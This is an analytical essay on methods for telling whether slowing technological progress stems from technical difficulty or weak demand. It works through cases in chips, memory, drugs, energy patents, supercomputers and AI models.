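cost per transistor = cost per wafer / working transistors per wafer

If a new generation doubles transistor density and raises the cost of a wafer by 40 percent, each transistor costs 30 percent less. If density and wafer cost both rise by 50 percent, each transistor costs the same as before.

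People in the industry disagree about whether transistors stopped getting cheaper after the 28 nm generation, which arrived in about 2011. *Economics after Moore's Law* says the steady decline in their cost began to level off that year with the introduction of the FinFET, a design that in effect stands the transistor on its side. Kressel goes further, saying that costs start to rise at the smallest sizes because printing such fine patterns takes special light sources and repeated exposures. As a result, the most advanced chips make sense only for products that sell in large volumes and need the highest performance, such as smartphones and cloud computers.

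Intel's 2015 chart for shareholders showed the opposite, though Flamm questioned its method. Both sides could be right about different companies, since a maker that sells huge numbers of expensive processors can spread its costs over more sales than a small one can.

Factory costs give a rough test. If a factory's cost rises by 13 percent a year and it keeps producing the same number of wafers, density also has to rise by 13 percent a year, doubling every 5.7 years, to stop the capital cost per transistor from increasing. If density doubled every two years, the traditional pace, that cost would fall by about 20 percent a year. But Kressel reports that industry sources expect density to double only once in the next ten years. At that pace, the capital cost per transistor would rise by about 5 percent a year.

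Density growth has slowed markedly since 2020, so it is more plausible now than in 2011 that transistors have stopped getting cheaper at the leading edge. However, the test covers only capital costs and assumes that they kept rising after 2014 as fast as before. Wafer prices would not be conclusive evidence either, because with so few makers left, a higher price could reflect a higher profit margin.

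Older factories make the problem worse for new ones. *Economics after Moore's Law* points out that once a factory has paid for itself, it costs little to keep making chips there. Customers who mainly want cheap transistors may therefore stay with the older generation. A company would then find weak demand for its newest chips, even though these customers would have switched to them, as they always had, if the new transistors had been cheaper.

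### How slower progress weakens demand

Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle that helped computers improve for decades. Better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. From 2000 to 2010, sales of personal computers grew an average of 9 percent a year. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories over about a decade.

The same cycle can run in reverse. When processors improve more slowly, their owners have less reason to replace them. Sales then grow more slowly or fall, the next factory becomes harder to pay for, and progress slows again. Americans replaced their smartphones every 23 months on average in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018, according to the published version. If the number of owners stays the same, that change reduces yearly sales by about a quarter.

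Slower progress also encourages customers to switch to specialised processors, which do fewer things but do them faster. Suppose a specialised chip is twice as fast as a general-purpose one. General-purpose chips would catch up in less than two years if they improved by 48 percent a year, but would take nine years at 8 percent.

The longer a specialised chip stays ahead, the easier it is to recover the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a buyer would need to make the switch worthwhile:

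| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed if general-purpose ones improve by 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

These rates of improvement come from the official price index for microprocessors, which probably exaggerated the slowdown, so the real shift was likely smaller. But any slowdown gives customers more reason to leave general-purpose processors, and each customer who leaves reduces the money available to improve them.

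Thompson and Spanuth compare this with the history of electric motors in the home. In 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, or 28 percent of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach sold a universal motor that could drive a variety of appliances for $11.50. If that motor had improved as quickly as processors later did, it might have become the standard. Instead, manufacturers came to put a different motor in each appliance.

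The cycle explains the slowdown in general-purpose processors better than it explains the slowdown in chip manufacturing as a whole. The same leading-edge factories can also make specialised chips, so buyers of those chips still help pay for the next generation. Spending on the design of general-purpose processors may fall while the factories have as many customers as ever.

### Which cause came first

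Late in a cycle like this, an analyst will find both weak demand and rising costs, whichever started it. The order of events gives some indication of which did.

| Evidence | Difficulty came first | Weak demand came first |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Holds up or grows while progress slows | Falls before progress slows |
| Project schedules | Well-funded projects run late | Firms postpone projects that were going well |
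| Upgrade intervals | Lengthen after products start to improve more slowly | Lengthen while products are still improving at the old rate |
| Cost of the next improvement | Rises faster than before, ahead of any fall in sales | Stays on its old path until sales fall |

For processors, most of the evidence suggests that technical difficulty came before weak demand. Clock speeds stalled around 2004, when Dennard scaling ended, while sales of personal computers were growing strongly. Research effort was still rising ten years later. Intel released its delayed generation of chips years late instead of cancelling it. The reports that buyers were waiting longer to upgrade date from 2014 to 2018, well after improvements in single-task performance had slowed. Factory costs are less informative because they had been climbing steadily since the early 1990s, in both good and bad years for the industry.

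However, sales growth could have hidden a loss of interest among existing owners, because many of the computers sold between 2000 and 2010 went to first-time buyers. Separate figures for first purchases and replacements would show whether this happened.

A chipmaker that expects fewer upgrades in five years may cut its research now. Progress then slows before sales do, which makes weak demand look like the result instead of the cause. Sales forecasts and investment plans from the time can help show which came first, because they record what the company believed when it set its budget. Weak demand probably came first if the company lowered its sales forecasts while its engineers were still on schedule, but the technology is the more likely cause if it lowered them only after the engineers had fallen behind.

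## Using changes in demand and competition as tests

The sixth check is to find an event that changed one possible cause of a slowdown but not the others, and see whether the rate of progress changed. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. The Thai floods were one, because they cut the supply of hard disks while hardly affecting demand. To explain a slowdown, an analyst needs an event that makes improvement more valuable to buyers, or that brings in a strong competitor, without making the technology easier to improve.

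If weak demand caused the slowdown, new demand should restore some of the lost progress. If the technology has become harder to improve, new demand will raise prices, profits and perhaps research budgets, but the metric will improve only slightly. A strong competitor shows whether the established firm could have offered something better all along.

A similar product that the event did not affect is a useful comparison. Suppose a product improved by 10 percent a year before the event and by 16 percent a year after it, while the unaffected product went from 10 to 13 percent. Something else probably raised both rates by 3 points, so the event accounts for only the other 3 points of the first product's increase.

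### Two common errors

One error is to expect a response too soon. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, and a new chip factory takes several years to build. An analyst who looks for results after a year will find none and may wrongly conclude that demand does not matter. Firms can also respond before an event if they expect it. It is safest to estimate the likely delay before looking at the data.

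The other error is to mistake more output for better technology. When demand rises, a manufacturer can run its factories harder, build more of them or sell a larger version of the same product, all without improving the technology. Similarly, industry uses less energy when energy prices rise, but *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) attributes only about a third of the reduction to new inventions. The rest comes from using more of other inputs in place of energy.

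### Ageing populations and new drugs

Better drugs attract more buyers, so a link between sales and innovation does not show which one caused the other. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using changes in demand that pharmaceutical research did not cause. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the American market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew.

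They divided drugs into 33 categories and calculated the potential market for each one as

market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × total income of the group)

They kept each group's spending share fixed, so the market could change only because the groups' incomes and sizes changed. They then estimated an equation that in essence was

ln(new drugs) = β × ln(market) + category constant + period constant

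The category constant accounts for lasting differences in how hard diseases are to treat, and the period constant accounts for anything that affected all drugs at once, such as slower approvals.

Between 1970 and 2000, American regulators approved 2,203 non-generic drugs in these categories. The estimate of β for these drugs was 3.8, so a 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 4 percent more new drugs. For the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the United States, β was 3.5.

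Actual drug use also rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent increase in the potential market, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to the actual market. This makes these large figures more plausible.

The timing suggests that companies plan ahead. The number of new drugs with new ingredients responded more strongly to the size of the market five years later than to its current size, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Given how long drugs take to develop, Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years in advance. An analyst who compared this year's demand with this year's research would miss most of the response.

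The main threat to this design is that some diseases may have become easier to treat while their markets grew. The estimates barely changed when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for federal research funding or left out the categories where biotechnology had advanced most. But when they allowed each of 16 broad groups of drugs to follow its own trend, the estimate for all non-copied drugs was 2.9 with a standard error of 5.1, which is too imprecise to show an effect. Leaving out antibiotics reduced the estimate to 1.7, with a standard error of 2.0. They also found no significant link between the American market and drug patents.

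Their method mainly measures how companies divide research among diseases. Without the period constants, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 0.22. Other changes over those decades may explain part of the drop, but the drop suggests that demand affects the total amount of research much less than it affects which diseases companies study. So when demand for a technology rises, its progress may speed up because researchers have moved to it from another field.

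Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used worldwide drug revenues and isolated changes in demand due to deaths by disease and national income. A 1 percent larger market was associated with only 0.23 percent more new drugs, so doubling the market would yield about 17 percent more. On average, each additional drug required $2.5 billion in extra revenue. One explanation they offer is that the industry is running out of easy discoveries. Another is that larger markets attract more competitors, which reduces the profit on each drug.

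Clinical trials seem to respond more strongly to market size than finished drugs do. Dubois and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Part D, which began to subsidise prescription drugs for elderly and disabled Americans in 2006. The study found 2.8 percent more early-stage trials for every 1 percent increase in market size. Trials are part of the research effort, and many fail. If demand raises the number of trials much more than the number of successful drugs, the technology may be getting harder to improve even while firms respond to demand.

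### Energy prices and the supply of ideas

Acemoglu and Linn tried to exclude technical difficulty from their estimate of demand, whereas *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) measured demand and difficulty together, using American patents in 11 energy technologies from 1970 to 1994. High energy prices make inventions that save or supply energy more valuable, and the oil crises of the 1970s raised prices sharply for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology.

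Inventors responded quickly, applying for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Over the long run, a 1 percent rise in energy prices increased energy patenting by 0.354 percent, so doubling the price would raise patenting by about 28 percent. In Popp's model, expected prices depend on past prices, and each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's, so about 61 percent of the full effect occurs within five years.

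Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, but energy prices kept rising until 1981. If demand were the only influence, patenting should have stayed high until prices fell. Weaker political support is an unlikely explanation, because the decline began under President Carter, when government support for energy research was at its highest.

To measure how useful the existing ideas were, Popp used the earlier patents that each new patent cites. Raw citation counts would be misleading, because a patent can collect more citations simply by having more successors. Popp instead calculated

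probability of citation = citations made / (earlier patents × later patents)

If 50 later patents make 100 citations to 100 earlier ones, there are 5,000 possible pairs, so the probability that a later patent cites a given earlier one is 2 percent. After adjusting for the age of the patents and for changes in citation habits, Popp found that newer energy patents were generally less likely to be cited than older ones, so inventors had fewer useful ideas to build on.

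Popp found that both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge affected invention. When he replaced the measure of knowledge with a time trend, the estimated effect of energy prices became negative, as if high prices had discouraged inventors. Popp's explanation is that high prices encourage research, which uses up the best ideas faster. A steady trend cannot account for this, so the resulting decline in invention is wrongly attributed to prices. An analyst who ignores how difficult invention has become can therefore get the effect of demand wrong.

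Some of the early burst may not have required much research. In a 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp suggests that inventors already knew how to make many of the new energy supply technologies but could not sell them until energy became expensive, when they took these ideas "off the shelf". So a rapid response to demand may show that firms had a stock of unused ideas, which they could use only once.

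Fewer citations might also mean that high prices encouraged people to patent weaker inventions, even if good ideas remained plentiful. Popp (2005), in *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, therefore separated the number of patents granted in the same year from the stock built up in earlier years. Patents were less useful to later inventors when either was large. This supports the idea that a field gradually uses up its best opportunities, but the study looked only at citations within each technology, so it could miss new opportunities from outside.

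### Desktop processors with four cores

Intel's Core 2 Quad brought four cores to desktop computers in 2007. In January 2017, Intel's best mainstream processor, the Core i7-7700K, still had four cores and, according to TechSpot, was nearly identical to a chip from August 2015. In March 2017, AMD launched its first Ryzen processors, which used a new core design called Zen and had eight cores. Intel released a mainstream chip with six cores seven months later.

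| Processor | Launch | Cores | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-860 | September 2009 | 4 | $284 |
| Intel Core i7-5820K (enthusiast range) | August 2014 | 6 | $389 |
| Intel Core i7-6900K (enthusiast range) | May 2016 | 8 | $1,089 |
| Intel Core i7-7700K | January 2017 | 4 | $339 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1700 | March 2017 | 8 | $329 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | March 2017 | 8 | $499 |
| Intel Core i7-8700K | October 2017 | 6 | $359 |
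| Intel Core i9-9900K | October 2018 | 8 | $488 |

Manufacturing limits can't explain why Intel kept its mainstream chips at four cores. It had sold six-core chips to enthusiasts for years, although these needed more expensive motherboards. Its six-core mainstream chip used a refined version of the same 14 nm process as the four-core chips of 2015. It was about a fifth larger than its predecessor, but its launch price was only $20 higher. Intel could therefore make a mainstream six-core chip, evidently at a profit, without a new generation of manufacturing.

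Software gave Intel less reason to add cores. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup from n cores when a program can divide a fraction p of its work among them:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If half of a program's work can run in parallel, going from four cores to eight makes the program only 11 percent faster. If 90 percent can, the program becomes 53 percent faster. Many home users ran programs like the first, so they would have paid little for extra cores.

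AMD's earlier chips support this explanation. AMD sold a six-core desktop processor for $295 in 2010 and an eight-core one for $245 in 2011, and still lost ground to Intel. But buyers may have avoided these chips because the cores were slow, rather than because they didn't want more cores. AMD's cores were slower than Intel's, and those in the eight-core chip shared some of their parts.

Software gradually became better at using several cores during the 2010s, partly because the game consoles released in 2013 had eight. But Intel's core counts rose suddenly, and the arrival of a strong competitor fits that timing much better. Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen to the top* says that Intel released its six-core chips early.

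Seven months is too short to design a processor, and there were reports in 2016 that Intel was planning a mainstream six-core chip. AMD had announced Zen in 2015, so Intel may have been preparing for it. Intel's next manufacturing process, 10 nm, was also late, and adding cores was one of the few ways left to improve its products. Ryzen probably affected the chip's release date and price more than Intel's decision to design it.

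AMD became competitive again partly because of cheaper design and better manufacturing. RedShark News' *2017 saw huge progressions in CPU design* reports that AMD built its eight-core chips from two four-core blocks, which cost less than a single eight-core design but slowed communication between the blocks. AMD had also moved from older manufacturing processes to a 14 nm one. Competition can therefore weaken because a rival has technical problems and recover when the rival solves them.

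The threat of losing sales to AMD was enough to make Intel change its products. AMD's share of the desktop market rose only from 9.9 to 12 percent during 2017, according to SlashGear's *Why Intel Lost Its CPU Crown To AMD*.

Digital Citizen's *Thirty Years of Desktop CPUs Shows How Intel and AMD Repeatedly Traded the Lead* also connects Intel's long stay at 14 nm with weak competition, but the delay seems to have been technical. After competition increased in 2017, Intel quickly offered more cores for a given price, doubling its mainstream core count to eight by October 2018. Yet it did not sell desktop processors with the smaller transistors of its 10 nm process until late 2021.

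A study of Intel and AMD casts doubt on the general claim that competition makes processors improve faster. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) fitted a model of the industry to data from 1993 to 2004. They estimated that without AMD, processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster, so a rate of 10 percent a quarter, for example, would become about 10.4 percent. Prices would have been 50 percent higher, and buyers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

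Processors last a long time, so a monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold. It has to offer something much better to persuade owners to upgrade, and higher profit margins make each upgrade more valuable. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements. Goettler and Gordon found that a monopolist would innovate less if enough of its customers were buying for the first time.

This is the opposite of Adner and Levinthal's simulation, in which a monopolist eventually stopped innovating because satisfied customers kept buying anyway. Which model fits better depends on whether people replace a product before it wears out. Goettler and Gordon's data come from a period when speed was improving rapidly, so their estimate may not apply to the 2010s.

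Their results on price fit what happened in 2017 better. Intel already knew how to make eight-core processors but charged $1,089 for one, while AMD's cheapest cost $329. For most of the decade, the main effect of weak competition was probably to keep extra cores expensive, rather than to stop Intel from developing them.

### Memory chips

DRAM prices stopped falling for several years after 2011, according to Flamm's export figures. The slowdown could have come from difficulty in making memory cells smaller, from too few factories or from weaker competition. These causes affect different parts of the equation

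bits produced = number of wafers × bits per wafer

A new factory raises the number of wafers, while a smaller memory cell raises the number of bits on each wafer. The price depends on both, as well as on demand and profit margins.

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away and the chip has to refresh it many times a second, so a capacitor that holds too little becomes unreliable. The amount it can hold is roughly proportional to the area of its walls, so manufacturers build it as a tall, thin cylinder. If they shrink its width by a factor of 1.4, they have to make it 1.4 times taller to keep the same wall area. This doubles the ratio of its height to its width, which makes it harder to etch and more likely to lean or collapse. Better insulating materials help, but they have become harder to find.

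The capacity of the largest standard chips has grown more slowly since about 2011. It doubled roughly every two years from about 1980, when it was 64 kilobits, to about 2011, when it was 4 gigabits. It then doubled only every four years, reaching 32 gigabits by 2023. Capacity is an imperfect measure of density because a manufacturer can also make the chip larger, but such a large change is hard to explain unless the cell was also shrinking more slowly.

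A surge in demand from data centres in 2017 and 2018 provides a rough test. It brought memory makers record profits, leaving them plenty of money for research. Yet the capacity of standard DRAM chips took about five years to double, from 16 gigabits in 2018 to 32 gigabits. If weak demand had been the main cause of the slowdown, capacity should have doubled sooner. The test is inconclusive because the boom was short, and because three companies made most of the world's DRAM and so may have felt little pressure to spend their profits on research.

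The shortage of 2025 and 2026 had a different cause. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. Micron, one of the three big makers, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory to produce the same number of bits. If a company moves a fifth of its wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, its output of ordinary memory falls by 20 percent and its total output of bits falls by about 13 percent, even though its technology is no worse.

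Small cuts in supply can cause large price rises because computer makers can't easily do without memory. With a price elasticity of −0.5, a 20 percent cut would raise the price by 56 percent. In practice, demand was also growing. The contract price of one common 8-gigabit chip rose from about $1.35 in March 2025 to about $9.30 in December. Manufacturers were phasing out this older type, so its price rose more than most. But manufacturing difficulty can't explain a nearly sevenfold rise in nine months.

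More factories should relieve the shortage, though not quickly. Micron began building one in Idaho in 2022 and did not expect it to produce wafers until 2027, partly because a slump in 2023 had made expansion less attractive. When new factories open, prices may fall rapidly for a year or two. That fall would show that capacity had been short, but not that the memory cell had become easy to shrink again.

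An analyst can check whether the boom has improved the technology by tracking bits per wafer for the same kind of memory over time. Comparing like with like matters because the growing share of high-bandwidth memory would make an overall average look worse. Any improvement that began with the profits of 2025 would probably not reach the market until towards the end of the decade.

DRAM is probably hard to shrink because of a limit of the current approach. Flash memory makers had similar trouble in the 2010s and solved it by stacking layers of cells. DRAM makers are trying to stack cells too, and to stand each cell's transistor upright, which could reduce the cell's area by about a third. Strong demand gives them more reason to finish this work but doesn't guarantee success.

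### Buyers who always want more speed

When no suitable event is available, an analyst can compare buyers with different needs. If a technology slowed because ordinary customers were satisfied, it should have kept improving at the same pace for customers who could always use more.

Supercomputer users can always put more computing power to use. Weather forecasters, for example, can always try a finer grid. Halving the distance between points in a three-dimensional model, and halving the time step to match, takes about 16 times as much computing. If demand alone had determined progress, supercomputers should have kept improving at the old rate.

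They did not. The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the fastest computers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. The table gives their speed in trillions of calculations per second.

| Position | June 1993 | June 2013 | November 2024 | Yearly growth, 1993–2013 | Yearly growth, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 33,900 | 1,742,000 | 94% | 41% |
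| 500th | 0.0004 | 97 | 2,310 | 85% | 32% |

The fastest machine became 16 times faster in a little over four years at the earlier rate, and in eight years at the later rate. The fastest computer in June 2013 was unusually far ahead of its rivals, which exaggerates the change in the first row, but growth in the speed of the 500th-ranked machine slowed just as clearly.

This is evidence against the idea that computing slowed only because people had enough of it. But supercomputer users have limited budgets, and

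speed of the machine = money spent × speed per dollar

If budgets had been growing and then levelled off, growth on the list would have slowed even with no change in the technology. A laboratory with a fixed budget can want much more computing than it is willing or able to pay for.

Budgets for the largest American machines kept rising. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Titan, which led the list in November 2012, cost about $97 million, while the laboratory's Frontier, which led in June 2022, cost about $600 million. Frontier was 63 times faster, an increase of 54 percent a year, but speed per dollar rose only about tenfold, or 27 percent a year. Titan reused cabinets from an earlier computer, so its price understates its full cost, and the gain per dollar was larger than these figures suggest. Frontier also used about 21 megawatts of power, compared with Titan's 8. The laboratory was willing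 to pay for more speed and electricity, but progress among the fastest machines still slowed.

The list also leaves out some of the world's fastest computers because submission is voluntary. China has stopped submitting its most powerful machines, and most AI companies do not submit their largest clusters. These omissions account for some of the list's slowdown since 2013.

Progress in supercomputers also depends on demand from other buyers, because most supercomputers use processors that chipmakers developed mainly for larger markets, such as servers, games and AI. If PC owners lose interest in faster chips, Intel and its rivals may spend less on improving them, which would slow progress for weather forecasters too. To rule out weak demand, an analyst should therefore also check whether research spending on the shared components fell. Research spending across chipmaking was still rising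 in 2014, so technical difficulty is the more likely reason for the slowdown that began around 2013.

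## Applying the checks to claims that AI progress has slowed

In November 2024, journalists began to report that progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, had stalled. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, said they had reached the point of diminishing returns.

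OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users were unimpressed. The claims returned in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* describes people in Washington quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI would not get much better.

People who believed AI had hit a wall gave three main explanations: companies were running out of good text to train on, making models bigger gave diminishing returns, and users could no longer notice the improvement. The first two are about technical difficulty, and the third is about demand.

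### What had supposedly slowed

The word "scaling" referred to at least three metrics: how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computing, how fast companies increase that amount, and how much more useful each increase makes the model.

Diminishing returns on the first metric were nothing new. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to

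(training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. This was already true when GPT-3 and GPT-4 impressed people, so diminishing returns can explain a slowdown only if returns began to diminish faster or if companies could no longer afford the next tenfold increase.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether the diminishing returns to pre-training compute became steeper. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months. Its methods can't have improved much between the smallest and the largest, so the models' benchmark scores show roughly how much extra compute helps. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and it scored at least as well as the trend across the Llama 3 models predicts.

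This is decent evidence against a sudden wall in pre-training, though not a strong result for GPT-4.5. The comparison extrapolates the pattern well beyond the largest Llama model. GPT-4.5 also came out almost two years after GPT-4, so better methods should have made it perform better than extra compute alone would predict.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm that scaling was over.

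Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a different explanation. After pre-training a model, developers post-train it to do particular things well. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to make models reason through a problem before answering, and post-training became much more effective.

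Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million and, with the new methods, would improve the model at least as much. A dollar would therefore buy about 100 times as much improvement if spent on post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a model trained with the new methods could match the original with $20 million of pre-training, which would reduce the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

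OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that this would have taken too many experiments, too much specially designed training data and too much time. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. So engineering difficulty mattered mainly because overcoming it would have caused a delay.

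Meanwhile, research effort was rising. OpenAI's spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An analyst who measured effort by the size of the final run would have concluded that it fell in 2025, when spending was projected to rise by about 80 percent.

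All of these figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI admits that the definition of training compute is itself uncertain. For example, if a large model writes practice material for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count. Still, a shift in spending fits the facts better than a limit on progress does. OpenAI moved its money to the stage of training that gave the best return, much as a mining company leaves a seam that still contains ore when it finds a richer one.

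Post-training was inexpensive to scale only while it used much less compute than pre-training. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and tripling it would then be about as expensive as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than either of its predecessors, unless data or suitable training tasks ran short.

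### Casual chat and hard tasks

The demand explanation has some support in ordinary conversation. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's co-founders, posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without saying which was which. Most voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five. This was an informal poll about taste, answered by whoever happened to be online, but the result resembles those of the blind tests in which people struggled to tell 8K video from 4K.

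Buyers did not think GPT-4.5 was worth its price either. Developers paid $75 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $150 per million tokens of output. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, calculates that this was 15 times the input price and 10 times the output price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers within five months and pointed them to a cheaper model.

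Buyers had not necessarily lost interest in better models, because programmers who wanted better code than GPT-4.5 wrote could get it elsewhere for less. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of the smaller Claude models made by its rival Anthropic.

A simple calculation shows why the same improvement can be invisible in chat and valuable elsewhere. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and a new version gets 99.9 percent right. Somebody who asks single questions will see a better answer about once in every hundred. But if a programming job takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, the chance of success is

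0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

for the old model and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, for the new one. Real models can often notice and correct their errors, so the true difference is smaller. But the value of a doubling in reliability clearly depends on the length of the task, just as the value of extra pixels depends on how close the screen is.

Usage figures don't separate the two kinds of demand. OpenAI's usage rose sharply after GPT-5 came out, which counts against the idea that customers saw it as a failure. But usage may have risen because the model was new or because OpenAI made it the default.

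### Spending and revenue in 2026

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and programmers, so its accounts are a better guide to demand for hard tasks. It earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Blodget's *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026) gives the figure for early 2026.

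| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | about 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | about 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed even in dollars, and the monthly figures look worse. Zhao, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites a calculation based on Anthropic's reported July pace of $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. An early figure for the whole quarter was $16.8 billion, which leaves $11.4 billion for August and September. That implies growth of only 3.4 percent a month, down from an average of about 33 percent a month since the end of 2025.

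This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The same method gives about 4.5 percent with the $17 billion in the official filing, and growth was faster still if $65 billion is the figure for the last day of July rather than the whole month. But revenue growth slowed sharply in all of these cases.

Price cuts explain some of the slowdown in revenue growth. Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise the third quarter's growth from 47 to about 52 percent, still far below 144 percent. This adjustment may overstate the effect of the price cuts, since customers would have bought less at the old prices.

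Spending by other firms supports the same conclusion. The payments company Ramp tracks more than 85,000 American businesses, and SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that AI spending by the heaviest spenders among them peaked in July 2026. Zhao reports that usage was still growing quickly while spending was flat at best, because prices had fallen and open models, which anyone can download and run, were taking a larger share. If demand had not otherwise changed, flat spending at falling prices would mean a price elasticity of about −1. Flat spending may also mean that many customers found a cheaper model good enough for their work, which would be saturation for those tasks.

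Other signs suggest that Anthropic had too little computing rather than too few customers. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million and mainly blamed computing bought on short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. A company whose customers had lost interest would have little reason to pay those prices. However, Nolan does not separate computing for customers from computing for research. The company also cited $2 billion in accounting charges for matching employees' donations, so the loss is a poor measure of the cost of serving customers.

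Comparisons between companies also need care, because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay through its cloud partners as revenue and treats the partners' share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running $20 billion below earlier projections, according to an October item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Revenue can miss a projection and still grow, so the shortfall may show only that the projection was too high.

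Revenue growth of more than 1,000 percent in a year is strong evidence that businesses will pay for today's models, but it doesn't show what they would pay for better ones. To estimate that, an analyst would want to know the price premium on each company's newest model, the share of customers who choose it, and how quickly they return to cheaper ones. Buyers may also be unable to use an improvement yet. AI Forecast Ledger cites a study in which programmers using AI produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the extra code fast enough. A model that writes better code would be worth little to such a firm until its staff could review the code faster.

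### What happened to the models

Revenue growth slowed in 2026, but AI models kept improving, and faster than most people had expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Professional-quality forecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies had generally been slightly too optimistic.

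Todd, whose forecasts were more optimistic than most, expected in August 2025 that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

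Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to the choice of baseline. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. However, Todd now thinks the revenue forecast could be too high. Its median was $225 billion a year for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Some of these measures will soon be useless for detecting a slowdown. A model that scores 94 percent on FrontierMath can gain only 6 more points, so scores must level off however quickly AI improves.

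The evaluation group METR took a more direct approach, spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from an index of many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

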